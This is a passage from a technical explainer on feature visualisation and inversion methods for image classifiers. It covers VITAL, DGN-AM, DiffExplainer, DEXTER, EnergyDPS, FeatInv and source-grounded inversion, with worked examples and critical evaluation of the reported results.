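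Suppose a channel has three positions. The generated image has the activations (5, 1, 3) there, and a single reference image has (2, 0, 4). In order, the reference values are 0, 2 and 4. The largest generated value is the 5, so its target is 4. The 1 is the smallest and gets 0, and the 3 gets 2. The full target is (4, 0, 2), and the mean squared error is

[(5 − 4)² + (1 − 0)² + (3 − 2)²] / 3 = 1.

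With rank matching, each activation is too high by 1, so the gradient pushes all three down equally and the peak stays where it is. Ordinary feature inversion would compare (5, 1, 3) with (2, 0, 4) position by position, giving an error of 11/3, or about 3.67. The search would then move the peak toward the third position, where the reference image has it.

VITAL uses the ranks from sorting only to choose the targets, then treats those targets as constants, so the derivative is that of an ordinary squared difference. This avoids differentiating the ranks themselves, which change in jumps and so have no useful derivative. Görgün and colleagues took this algorithm, called sort-matching, from *Exact Feature Distribution Matching for Arbitrary Style Transfer and Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022). Style transfer repaints one picture in the style of another.

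Averaging after sorting also preserves peaks. If two reference images have an eye in different places, a channel that detects eyes might have the values (4, 0, 0) in one and (0, 0, 4) in the other. Averaging by position would give (2, 0, 2), or two weak eyes that neither image contains, while averaging by rank gives one value of 4 and two of 0.

Matching real activations also discourages repetition in VITAL's images. For example, a channel for pepper stalks might typically have one value of 4 and three of 0. An image with a stalk at all four positions has the activations (4, 4, 4, 4). Three of them have a target of 0, so the error is 12. Activation maximisation on that channel would score this image higher than one with a single stalk.

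The loss doesn't depend on where in the image a value occurs, though. Because VITAL sorts each channel separately, the loss also doesn't depend on which channels are active at the same place. An image could in principle have the right amount of eye, ear and fur in the wrong arrangement. Each neuron in a deep layer covers a large region of the image, which limits this problem but doesn't rule it out. Görgün and colleagues report unrealistic structure in images of a Persian cat and a husky, and attribute missing local detail to the loss. People found vacuum cleaners and ambulances hard to recognise. Görgün and colleagues say in conference slides that spatial coherence suffers most in non-rigid objects.

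The choice of layers also matters. Matching only an early block of ResNet50 reproduces colours and textures. Later blocks add shape, but also high-frequency noise. Matching the first and last blocks was enough to produce good images, though Görgün and colleagues used all five. They needed different weights for other networks, multiplying the last block's loss by 100 in one and by 0.1 in another. MACO has no comparable settings to tune.

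### Weighting activations by relevance

The patches that most activate an inner unit may share a background unrelated to what the unit detects. If a unit detects animals' ears and most of the animals stand on grass, the channels that respond to grass will be active in the reference images, and plain matching will produce an image that includes grass.

VITAL deals with this by using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to estimate which activations contributed to the unit's response. LRP starts from the unit's activation and divides it among the unit's inputs in proportion to how much each one added to the weighted sum. It then divides each input's share among that input's own inputs, and so on back through the network. For example, suppose an ear channel with activation 3 feeds into the unit with weight 2, and a grass channel with activation 5 has weight 0. The ear channel gets a relevance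 of 6 and the grass channel gets 0, even though the grass channel is more active.

For inner units, VITAL multiplies each activation by its relevance before sorting and matching. In the example, this leaves 18 for the ear channel and 0 for the grass channel. Görgün and colleagues show the same effect in ResNet50 with a unit that detects an ear. In an earlier block, one channel is strongly active on the ears of a reference image and another on its background, but LRP marks only the ears as relevant. The weighting removes irrelevant features that otherwise appear in the visualisation.

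With this weighting, drawing a background doesn't reduce the loss. A channel with no relevance in either the reference images or the generated one adds nothing to the loss, so the parts of the image that are irrelevant to the unit stay close to the random noise they started from. VITAL then fades these parts out with a transparency map like MACO's.

It can also explain a direction in a layer, which involves many neurons. LRP then starts from the direction's weights, at the position where the activations align most closely with that direction.

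VITAL takes about 40 seconds to produce an image for a class, including the time to process the reference images. Görgün and colleagues report that MACO takes 23 to 28 seconds and DeepInversion one to three minutes. For an inner unit, VITAL needs two to three minutes, partly because LRP requires an extra backward pass. DeepInversion is more competitive for producing thousands of images. Yin and colleagues made 215,000 images in 2,800 GPU-hours, or about 47 seconds each, and starting at half the resolution cut this to about 4 seconds.

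### Does the picture show the unit or the reference images?

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues arranged methods on a scale from no regularisation to picking photographs from a dataset. Methods nearer the photographic end produce more realistic pictures but carry a greater risk of misleading correlations. An unconstrained search can separate a bird from the branch it sits on, which photographs alone often can't. VITAL loses some of that advantage, because if every reference image shows a bird on a branch, the activations to be matched include those for branches.

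For a class, the word "regularisation" understates the risk in VITAL. Its published loss has no term for the unit's own activation, and by default it doesn't use relevance for classes, so only the choice of photographs connects the picture to the class unit. DeepInversion still has a term that rewards the right classification.

Zhou and colleagues class VITAL as activation maximisation and object that the regulariser's preferences influence the images such methods produce. That description fits DeepInversion better. VITAL has at least as much in common with searching a dataset, which they treat separately and criticise for depending on a cutoff, because a slightly different threshold can change which images count and therefore what the unit seems to mean. VITAL uses such a cutoff to select its reference patches for inner units.

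In one of Görgün and colleagues' examples, the pictures made for the inner units most relevant to the "pineapple" class showed groups of fruit. The researchers read this as a sign of overfitting, since many training photographs of pineapples show such groups. *Inceptionism* had drawn a similar conclusion from pictures of dumbbells with arms, but no photograph had guided that search towards an arm, so the arm probably came from the network. VITAL's reference patches may already have contained groups of fruit, so the groups in its pictures may have come from the patches instead. LRP should have removed the other fruits if the units ignored them, so overfitting is a plausible explanation, but that conclusion depends on LRP being accurate.

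When Görgün and colleagues chose the reference images at random, without regard to class or activation, the pictures became incoherent and revealed nothing useful. For inner units that respond to unrelated things, they sorted 1,000 patches into clusters and ran VITAL on each cluster. For one channel that responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, this produced a separate picture of each. That is useful, but it also means that the picture one gets of a unit depends on the references used.

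The number of photographs matters less. Görgün and colleagues measured how often CLIP, a separate network that matches pictures with text, picked the right class for a visualisation. The rate rose from 57.6% with 5 photographs to 66.6% with 50, and was 65.7% with 100. With photographs from ImageNet's test set instead of its training set, the rate was 61.6%. So VITAL doesn't rely on photographs the network has seen. But if birds sit on branches in the training set, they probably do in the test set too, and this comparison would not expose the problem.

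The corruption experiment comes closer. Görgün and colleagues contaminated the references for each class with images from outside it:

| Images from outside the class | Target model picks the right class | CLIP picks the right class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

They take the gradual decline as evidence of stability, and point out that even the contaminated pictures are better than those from earlier methods. The middle column is less reassuring, because the target model classified the pictures as well as before even though they got worse by CLIP's measure. A high score from the target model therefore can't show that everything in a picture belongs to the class.

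Random contamination is also an easier case than a shared background, because the effects of twenty unrelated images partly average out, while the effect of a branch that appears in all 50 photographs does not. Görgün and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would use reference images that all share something the unit is known to ignore and check whether it appears in the resulting picture.

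Without relevance weighting, VITAL drew a whole mushroom for the class "agaric". When relevance weighting was added, only the cap and the colour of the spores remained, and Görgün and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses only these. If so, the stem in the default picture came from the photographs and not from anything the class unit needs. The researchers describe a trade-off between pictures that are easy to understand and pictures that are faithful to the model, and for classes they chose ease of understanding. The evidence that the classifier doesn't use the stem is an estimate by LRP, although Guided Backpropagation, another way of tracing relevance, also singled out the important regions.

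It is less clear how much VITAL loses in practice by relying on photographs. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* tested whether people could predict which of two image patches would change a unit's activation more when covered. Images optimised with Olah and colleagues' method helped, but no more than photographs from the dataset did. So even if optimisation does separate causes from correlates, it gave the participants no measurable advantage over photographs.

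## Using generative models to supply realism

VITAL needs about 50 photographs for every unit to keep its pictures natural. An image generator, a neural network trained on a large collection of images to produce new ones, can replace these photographs. Because the generator has learned from those images, restricting the search to its output avoids static without hand-written rules about pixels or frequencies.

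Researchers have connected generators to target models in three main ways. They search over the generator's input code, search over a text prompt, or use the unit's activation to steer the generator as it forms an image. The resulting images look far more natural than those from earlier searches, but it is harder to tell which parts come from the unit rather than the generator.

### Searching over a generator's codes

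Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator that Dosovitskiy and Brox had built for feature inversion. Dosovitskiy and Brox ran photographs through CaffeNet, a classifier with eight layers, and recorded the activations of an inner layer. They then trained the generator to rebuild each photograph from this list of activations, called its code. Training penalised three things:

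- pixels that differed from those of the photograph;
- activations that differed from those the photograph produced in CaffeNet;
- any difference from real photographs that a second network, in training at the same time, could detect.

The new method, DGN-AM (deep generator network activation maximisation), keeps the weights of both the generator G and the target model fixed. It searches for the code y that maximises

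a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖,

where a is the unit's activation and λ is 0.005. At each step, backpropagation computes the usual gradient for the pixels and then carries it through the generator to the code. The best codes came from CaffeNet's sixth layer and have 4,096 numbers, compared with about 155,000 for an image. Hardly any code produces static, so the search has almost no way to follow the high-frequency part of the gradient.

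The two-pixel unit from earlier, with activation max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1), shows a benefit and a drawback of using a generator. Suppose the generator has a single code number c and can only produce the image (c, c). With the image's length capped at 1, the search ends at about (0.71, 0.71), where the activation is 1.12. Without the generator, the search reached an activation of 1.24 at (0.89, 0.45). The generator makes the two pixels equal, much as neighbouring pixels are in photographs, but the image no longer shows that the first pixel counts twice as much as the second.

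The generator had learned only from codes that real photographs produce, and other codes can give poor images. Nguyen and colleagues therefore kept each number in the code between 0 and three standard deviations of its values for real photographs. This improved the images substantially. They chose the other settings by looking at the results. They also found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated its unit.

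Codes from convolutional layers produced the familiar repeated fragments, while codes from the sixth layer produced coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because each number in a convolutional code describes one small region, whereas each number in a sixth-layer code depends on the whole image. With a convolutional code, the search has to adjust many regions separately, and nothing determines whether the image shows one robin or four.

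The same generator worked well for a network trained to classify places, which had nearly the same design as CaffeNet. The images were worse for GoogLeNet and even worse for ResNet, whose designs are less like CaffeNet's. Training a new generator for each target model would avoid this but take a lot of computation.

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues add that the images for a unit lacked variety and resembled the nine real images that activated it most. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) dealt with this by turning the search into random sampling. Each step changes the code h as follows:

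h ← h + ε₁ ∂log P(class | G(h))/∂h + ε₂ ∂log P(h)/∂h + noise

The ε₁ term makes the classifier more confident of the class. The ε₂ term moves the code towards codes typical of photographs. It comes from a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from codes. The random noise stops the process from settling on a single image. Over many steps, the images roughly follow the distribution of natural images, weighted by the classifier's confidence that each image belongs to the class.

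### Searching over prompts

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until an image remains. In text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, a written prompt guides every step. A text encoder first turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and a search can adjust those numbers the way DGN-AM adjusts a code.

*DiG-IN* (2023) used Stable Diffusion in this way to visualise neurons. It generates eight images for each of many objects, with prompts of the form "a photograph of [object]", and starts the search from the object that activates the neuron most. It aims to find one concept per neuron rather than a complete list of concepts.

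Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, search for a prompt that works for any starting noise:

t* = argmax E_z[ a(G(z, t)) ]

Here t is the prompt, z is the starting noise, and G(z, t) is the resulting image. The prompt is "soft", meaning that some of its entries are lists of numbers that can vary freely and need not match any word. Each step of the search draws new noise, because a prompt optimised for one noise pattern would fit only that pattern. Backpropagating through hundreds of denoising steps would be very slow, so the method uses a faster diffusion model that needs fewer than ten. The finished prompt can produce any number of different images. Adding fixed words such as "a texture of" or "a shape of" limits the search to one aspect of the class.

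Pennisi and colleagues argue that DGN-AM's generator hides biases. For CaffeNet's "bee" class, DGN-AM produced bees, while DiffExplainer produced flowers without any bee. For "dog sled", DiffExplainer produced dogs, snow and trees. They conclude that DGN-AM can only return the kinds of images its generator learned from, and that a text prompt allows a wider search. The flower pictures suggest that CaffeNet uses flowers as a cue for bees, but they don't show that a bee would raise the score less. DGN-AM's bee pictures aren't wrong just because flowers also raise the score.

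A test with a known answer gives firmer support. Pennisi and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate age from faces, using data in which each age group contained only one ethnicity. DiffExplainer's images for the age groups clearly showed the planted link between age and ethnicity. However, the method is unstable because some starting points lead to a poor local optimum and an unclear image.

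Soft prompts are also unreadable. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, search for real words instead. They give BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, a sentence with several blanks, and put a list of adjustable numbers in front of it. The search changes only these numbers:

1. BERT scores every word in its vocabulary for each blank.
2. The Gumbel-softmax, a function that adds random noise to the scores, selects one word per blank. It has a smooth approximation through which gradients can pass.
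3. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence.
4. The target model computes the unit's activation, and backpropagation carries the gradient all the way back to the adjustable numbers.

The gradient is very weak by the time it gets there, so DEXTER records which word has had the highest average activation so far for each blank, and adds a term that rewards BERT for choosing that word again.

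Carnemolla and colleagues compared prompts for 30 ImageNet classes, generating 100 images per class from each. They report a mean activation score of 75.4 for DEXTER, and 11.8 when the extra term was removed. A score of 100 appears to mean that every image activated its class. Prompts containing just the class name scored 64.7, ChatGPT descriptions 59.9, and DiffExplainer captions 39.8.

DEXTER's search helped most, compared with using the class name, when the classifier relied on something other than what the label suggests. For the 15 classes that the classifier recognises by incidental features such as the background, DEXTER scored 63.0 and the class name 43.1. For the 15 that it recognises by the object itself, the scores were 87.9 and 86.4. Scores varied widely between classes, though, with a standard deviation of 31 for DEXTER in the first group. Finding a prompt takes about ten minutes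 per class.

### Why a maximum is an untypical image

DGN-AM and the pixel-based methods look for the image that scores highest. Zhou and colleagues object that such an image can be unrepresentative even when the search works perfectly. Write s(x) for the unit's activation and R(x) for the regulariser. The image that maximises s(x) − λR(x) also maximises

π(x) ∝ exp(s(x) − λR(x)),

because a larger exponent always gives a larger exponential. If π describes how often each image occurs, the search returns the most probable single image. With many pixels, that image can look nothing like the ones that π usually produces.

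If each of the 155,000 numbers in an image is drawn separately from a bell curve centred on mid-grey, the image looks like static. The most probable single image is nevertheless plain grey, because each number is most likely to be close to mid-grey, but in practice that image would never be drawn. Zhou and colleagues describe this in terms of an image's length, measured from mid-grey. With d numbers of standard deviation 1, nearly all images have a length close to √d. The chance of drawing one less than half as long is at most exp(−9d/64), which is below one in a million for 100 numbers.

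They also give an example of this from a real unit, a sparse feature in the vision model DINOv3. In images that activate it moderately, the main evidence is a tennis court, a green surface with white lines. As the activation rises, a tennis ball becomes prominent and the surroundings vary more. Someone who saw only the images that activate it most strongly would call it a tennis ball feature and miss the court. This is a single example, but it supports showing images from a range of activation levels, not just the highest.

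### The distribution closest to natural images

Zhou and colleagues' alternative is the distribution q that stays closest to the distribution p of natural images while its average activation reaches a chosen level m. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) ),

which is zero if q and p are the same and grows as q favours images that are rare under p. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

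The answer is to multiply the probability of each image by an exponential of its activation:

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The strength β is zero if natural images already reach the level m. Otherwise, β is the value that makes the average activation equal to m. There is only one such value, because the average rises steadily with β.

To see why no other distribution does better, take any q whose average activation is at least m. Since log(q_β(x)/p(x)) = βs(x) − log Z, its divergence from p splits into two parts:

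KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β E_q[s] − log Z

E_q[s] is the average activation under q. It is at least m, and βm − log Z is exactly KL(q_β‖p). Therefore

KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q_β‖p) + KL(q‖q_β).

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals q_β. So q_β is the unique closest distribution.

An example with three types of image makes this concrete:

| | Type A | Type B | Type C | Mean activation | Divergence from natural images |
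|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 1 | 3 | | |
| Share of natural images | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Keep activations of at least 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 2.30 nats |
| Multiply by exp(βs), β = ln 4 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 1.2 | 1.02 nats |
| Maximise the activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4.61 nats |

With β = ln 4, the factors for the three types are 1, 4 and 64. The weights become 0.90, 0.36 and 0.64, and dividing them by their total, 1.90, gives the shares in the table. The mean activation is the same as with the cutoff, but the divergence is less than half as large.

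The cutoff corresponds to searching a dataset for images above a threshold. Nine out of ten images that pass the threshold only just reach it. If the threshold rises from 1 to 1.1, type B disappears and the mean activation jumps from 1.2 to 3. A small change in β shifts the shares under q_β only slightly. Pure maximisation shows only type C, although the unit also responds to type B, which is nine times as common.

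The formula has its own drawback at this low level, because nearly half of its images are type A, which doesn't activate the unit at all. A viewer shown four images would probably see one or two unrelated to the unit. A larger β removes most of these. With β = ln 10, about 85% of the images are type C, about 8% each are types A and B, and the mean activation is 2.62. The choice of m therefore matters a great deal, and the theory doesn't determine which level explains a unit best.

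The inequality also shows a limitation of searching over prompts, which can produce only certain distributions of images. If none is close to q_β, KL(q‖q_β) is large for every prompt, and reaching the required activation takes the images further from natural ones than necessary. This should matter little for a class called "goose", since the word is a good prompt, but more for an inner feature that no phrase describes well. Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER on one DINOv3 feature that seems to respond to wing-like patterns, and it reached an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15.

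### Steering the denoising steps

To sample from q_β, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model that takes no prompt, and let the activation guide it directly. They call the method EnergyDPS. The diffusion model stands in for the distribution of natural images, p. It estimates the score of a noisy image, which is the direction in which the image becomes more probable fastest. The loop runs from step i = N down to 1:

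1. Start with an image of pure noise, x_N.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the score û of the current image x_i.
3. Predict the clean image behind the noise: x̂₀ = (x_i + (1 − ᾱ_i)û) / √ᾱ_i. The known number ᾱ_i is close to 0 for an image of almost pure noise and close to 1 for a nearly clean one.
4. Take an ordinary denoising step, which mixes x_i with x̂₀ and adds a little new noise. Call the result x′.
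5. Run x̂₀ through the target model and compute the activation s(x̂₀) and its gradient with respect to x_i.
6. Set the next image to x′ + ζ_i β ∇s(x̂₀), where ζ_i is a step size, and return to step 2.

Step 5 uses the predicted clean image because the target model was trained on clean images, and its activations on a very noisy one would mean little. The gradient passes through the target model and then through the diffusion model. Neither model needs further training, so the same code works for thousands of features.

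The loop only approximates q_β. A noisy image could still turn into many different clean ones, and the exact correction depends on the average of exp(βs) over all of them. EnergyDPS instead uses the activation of the single prediction x̂₀. Early on, this prediction is a blurry average of very different images, and its activation may be unlike any of theirs. Zhou and colleagues prove that the exact correction would sample from q_β, and acknowledge that EnergyDPS gives up exactness for generality. A separate network could learn the correction, but each combination of feature and β would need its own network.

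In their experiments, they also switch off the guidance whenever the activation exceeds a set cap. This prevents extreme images but probably leaves the activations closer together than under q_β.

### Comparing the methods on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on sparse features from an intermediate layer of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. They found the features by training a variant of a sparse autoencoder on a million ImageNet photographs. They picked 100 features at random from those with high activations and visualised each with EnergyDPS, DiffExplainer and MACO, which fixes the strength of each spatial frequency. They tuned each method to reach about the same activation as the top four dataset images, so that no method could produce more realistic images just by activating the feature less.

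Two automatic measures, QualiCLIP and NRQM, scored the quality of the images. Four people and two AI models then looked at sets of four images without knowing which method had produced them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clearly it showed, from 1 (not visible) to 4 (very clear).

| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
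| QualiCLIP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Mean rating by people | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Rating by GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Rating by Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |
| Seconds per image | 48 | 217 | 96 |

All six raters put EnergyDPS first, but people differed greatly on how far ahead it was. One gave it 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave it 3.57 and MACO 1.02. The paper's scores for the four people average 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer. These averages don't quite match the means the paper reports, which put DiffExplainer ahead of MACO. EnergyDPS leads by almost a full point in both sets of figures, but the small difference between MACO and DiffExplainer means little.

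The raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS. Zhou and colleagues converted the descriptions into vectors with CLIP and measured their variance, which was 0.251 for EnergyDPS, 0.264 for DiffExplainer and 0.292 for MACO.

Results from two other layers support the same conclusion, though less consistently. In a later layer, EnergyDPS and MACO had nearly equal QualiCLIP scores, at 0.428 and 0.427, but EnergyDPS still did much better on NRQM.

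The choice of unit also made a large difference. GPT-5.4 rated EnergyDPS images of 100 random neurons at 2.24 on average, against 2.90 for the 100 sparse features. Ratings were above 2.5 for 28% of the neurons and 74% of the features. Some of the success of EnergyDPS therefore comes from visualising units that have a clearer meaning, though MACO and DiffExplainer had the same advantage in the main comparison.

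The study shows that people can more easily see a common theme in EnergyDPS's images. It did not test whether the theme is correct, for example by checking whether a rater's description predicts which new photographs activate the feature. A method that stays close to natural images has an advantage on ratings like these, because natural images are easier to describe.

### Visualising features inside a diffusion model

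A diffusion model can also be the target. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, visualise sparse autoencoder features inside a version of Stable Diffusion. They run activation maximisation on the model's latent image, a compressed version that a decoder later expands into pixels. They first find the denoising steps at which a feature is most often among the strongest, since a feature may play different roles early and late. They then amplify the feature while the model generates an image, and run 100 steps of gradient ascent from the result. Without such a start, the search returned noise. One feature consistently produced strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The dataset images that activated it shared this diagonal layout but no object or texture, so the pattern is easy to miss without the visualisation. The starting images showed no consistent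 diagonal, so the pattern probably came from the search. Single channels of the same layer gave less coherent pictures, such as mixed eyes, paws and fur. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the images by eye and studied one layer of one model.

### How much comes from the generator?

Olah and colleagues raised the main objection to learned priors in 2017. They said these priors produce the most realistic images, but it may be unclear what came from the target model and what came from the prior. For instance, DGN-AM's picture for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass. Nguyen and colleagues say this makes it more likely that the unit has learned to use grass as context. But the generator learned from photographs in which lawn mowers usually stand on grass, so it might add grass to any picture of a lawn mower.

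They tested whether the generator makes every image look like a photograph by training three networks, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered copies. For one network they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the images. They used the same generator for all three. The visualisations of the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details, while those of the ordinary classes often looked normal. So the generator doesn't force every image to look like a photograph, and global structure in DGN-AM's images can be evidence about the unit.

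For some classes, such as "school bus", DGN-AM never showed a whole object in a standard pose. Only 2% of the training photographs of school buses showed one. Nguyen and colleagues moved these photographs into a separate class, did the same for four other classes, and trained a new network. DGN-AM then produced a complete bus with wheels and windows for the new class. The generator could therefore already draw a whole bus, and the earlier images lacked one because of what the original unit had learned.

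Both experiments made a large change that affected a whole class, and the generator could draw the result. They don't settle smaller questions, such as whether the lawn mower unit detects grass. The generator also draws the faces of people and animals poorly, so a bad picture of a face is weak evidence about the unit.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER by starting the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". It still found features relevant to the right class, which shows that the search can recover from a bad start. The test is weaker evidence about biases that come from BERT and Stable Diffusion, because changing the starting word doesn't remove them.

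Zhou and colleagues say that their visualisations should be understood relative to the diffusion model that produced them. When they replaced it with one trained only on faces, QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which they take as a sign that a narrow generator distorts the results. The other image-quality score hardly moved, from 6.78 to 6.74. A face model is clearly a poor choice for features that respond to tennis balls or mesh, yet it still beat MACO on both scores, so we can learn very little from these scores about whether the generator has distorted the explanation.

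Matching the activation doesn't settle the question either, because very different images can activate a feature equally strongly. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues guided the sampling with both a feature and an unrelated text prompt about a great white shark. As they increased the prompt's influence, the content of the images changed completely, while the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. They use this to argue against adding outside goals to the search. It also shows that something other than the feature determines which of the equally activating images appears, which in EnergyDPS without a prompt is the diffusion model.

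The formula for q_β multiplies the probabilities of all images with the same activation by the same factor, so their relative proportions stay as they were in p. Suppose a unit responds only to birds, equally to every bird, and 80% of natural bird images include a branch. Then 80% of the bird images under q_β will also include a branch, although the unit ignores branches. Because EnergyDPS samples faithfully from its target distribution, it shares this problem with collections of photographs. Looking at many samples helps only if enough of them show a bird without a branch.

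Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite risk, that a natural-image prior may leave out evidence the model uses but that doesn't look natural. The camera grid that MACO can't show clearly would be an example, if the diffusion model had never learned to reproduce it.

Testing the target model directly can get round the objection. Nguyen and colleagues used DGN-AM to generate videos for a network that classifies human activities, and the frames did not follow one another smoothly. The generator could have caused this, because it produces single images. They therefore shuffled the frames of a real video, and the classification hardly changed, so the network was ignoring their order.

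## Newer ways to invert a feature

The original form of feature inversion runs a new search for every image and relies on a regulariser to choose among the preimages. A better prior can improve that search. For example, MACO's fixed magnitudes also work with an inversion loss. Other methods replace the search. Some train a second network to turn activations into images, and one from 2026 sends the activations back through the target model itself.

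### Training a network to decode activations

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a simpler forerunner of the generator that DGN-AM searches over. Their decoder f takes the activations φ of one CaffeNet layer and returns an image. They trained it on ImageNet photographs to minimise

E[ ‖x − f(φ)‖² ],

where the average runs over the photographs x. Mahendran and Vedaldi had compared activations, but this loss compares pixels, and the activations serve only as the decoder's input. Each layer needed its own decoder, and training took 15 to 60 passes through the dataset. After that, a reconstruction took about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for the search.

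When the loss is a squared error, the best guess is an average:

f(φ₀) = E[ x | φ = φ₀ ].

The best guess is the average of all natural images that yield φ₀, weighted by how common they are. For example, a unit might return the brighter pixel of a two-pixel image, max(x₁, x₂). If the only natural images with an activation of 1 are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they are equally common, the best guess is (0.5, 0.5). Its activation is 0.5, so this average of two preimages isn't itself a preimage. In a photograph, the same averaging blurs an edge if the layer doesn't preserve its exact position. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore interpret the blur as a measure of what the layer has discarded.

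Their reconstructions from convolutional layers looked much like the photographs, with less detail at each deeper layer. More surprisingly, the decoder recovered colours and the rough positions of objects even from the final class scores. When they changed a red apple in a photograph to green or blue, the apple in the reconstruction changed colour too. Setting the five highest class scores to zero made little difference, so most of the information about the image was in the remaining scores. The reconstructions also hardly changed when they replaced every non-zero activation in the sixth layer with the same fixed value, so almost everything the decoder needed was in the pattern of which neurons were active.

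The decoder also adds information that the features don't contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained one on HOG, a hand-designed description of the edges in a greyscale image. Its reconstructions often had the right colours for sky, sea and grass, although HOG contains no colour, and sometimes had wrong ones. So if a reconstruction shows green grass, the activations may contain the colour green or only the texture of grass. The blue apple is better evidence that the activations contain colour, because a decoder relying on its training images would be unlikely to make an apple blue.

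### FeatInv: sampling images instead of averaging them

A decoder that generates one plausible image at a time can avoid blurry images. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) built such a decoder from MiniSD, a version of Stable Diffusion that generates 256 × 256 pixel images. They inverted features from the last layer that still has a spatial grid, which in ResNet50 has 7 × 7 positions and 2,048 channels.

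FeatInv enlarges the grid to 32 × 32 and passes it through a small convolutional network. The result goes into a ControlNet, a trainable copy of parts of the diffusion model that adds its outputs to those of the frozen original. These additions are zero at first, so training starts from a working image generator. Training uses the usual diffusion task of predicting the noise in a noisy photograph, here with the photograph's feature map as a guide. The text prompt is the same for every image and specifies only high quality. Training took 45 to 60 hours on two GPUs for each target model.

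This training never compares activations, so it doesn't guarantee that a reconstruction's activations will match the original ones. Neukirch and colleagues tested the match afterwards on 10,000 validation photographs. They ran each reconstruction through the target model and measured the cosine similarity between its activations and the original ones at each grid position. They also counted how often the model's top class for the photograph was its top class for the reconstruction, and how often it was among the top five. FID measures how far a set of images is from real photographs, and lower is better. ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional network, and SwinV2 is a vision transformer.

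| Target model | Input to the decoder | Cosine similarity | Top class agrees | In top five | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | full grid | 0.40 | 63% | 87% | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt | full grid | 0.61 | 76% | 94% | 7.1 |
| SwinV2 | full grid | 0.57 | 81% | 95% | 11.6 |
| ResNet50 | average over the grid | 0.09 | 22% | 47% | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt | average over the grid | 0.18 | 18% | 42% | 31.0 |
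| SwinV2 | average over the grid | 0.14 | 23% | 47% | 36.2 |

Keeping the grid clearly helps. Earlier work had used the averaged version, which loses the layout of the image and often the object too.

Neukirch and colleagues call the alignment for the two modern networks very good, but a cosine similarity of about 0.6 is still well short of 1. The agreement on classes is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a decoder that recovered little more than the class could score nearly as well. When they had MiniSD generate pictures of each class from a prompt containing its name, the three models put 68%, 71% and 72% of the pictures in the right class. The two tests aren't quite the same, because the reconstructions have to agree with the model's own prediction for a photograph.

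Agreement on classes also reveals little about any particular target model. Reconstructions from SwinV2's activations matched ResNet50's top class 77% of the time, more often than reconstructions from ResNet50's own activations did. This does at least mean that the pictures aren't adversarial images that work on only one network.

The reconstructions from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 closely matched the photographs' colours and fine details. Those from ResNet50 kept the content and layout but often changed the colours and textures. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the networks' activations. A ResNet50 trained with a newer recipe reached a cosine similarity of 0.50, so architecture alone can't explain the difference.

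FeatInv may be more informative when used to compare two pictures. Neukirch and colleagues split ConvNeXt's activations for the bird class "indigo bunting" into three components and reduced one of them to a quarter of its strength. They decoded the original and altered activations from the same starting noise, repeated this with five noise patterns, and took the median difference at each pixel. Weakening the three components changed the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches and leaves, respectively. The diffusion model's biases affect both pictures in a pair, so the difference comes from the altered component. But the decoder was trained only on activations from real photographs, and altered activations may be unlike any of them, which may be why strengthening a component worked less well than weakening it.

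### Sending activations back through the source image's computation

Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, objects that matching the activations leaves the choice of image to the starting noise and the regulariser, and that learned decoders add a mapping that isn't part of the target model. Shu's alternative also uses information about how the target model behaved while processing the source image.

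The method needs two kinds of derivative product. Let h be the activations of an earlier layer and u those of a later one. The Jacobian J is a matrix that gives how fast each activation in u changes with each activation in h. It depends on the source image, because the image determines which ReLUs are on, which position has the largest value in each max-pooling window, and the attention weights in a transformer.

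- The Jacobian–vector product (JVP) is Jv. It takes a small change v in the earlier activations and returns the resulting change in the later ones.
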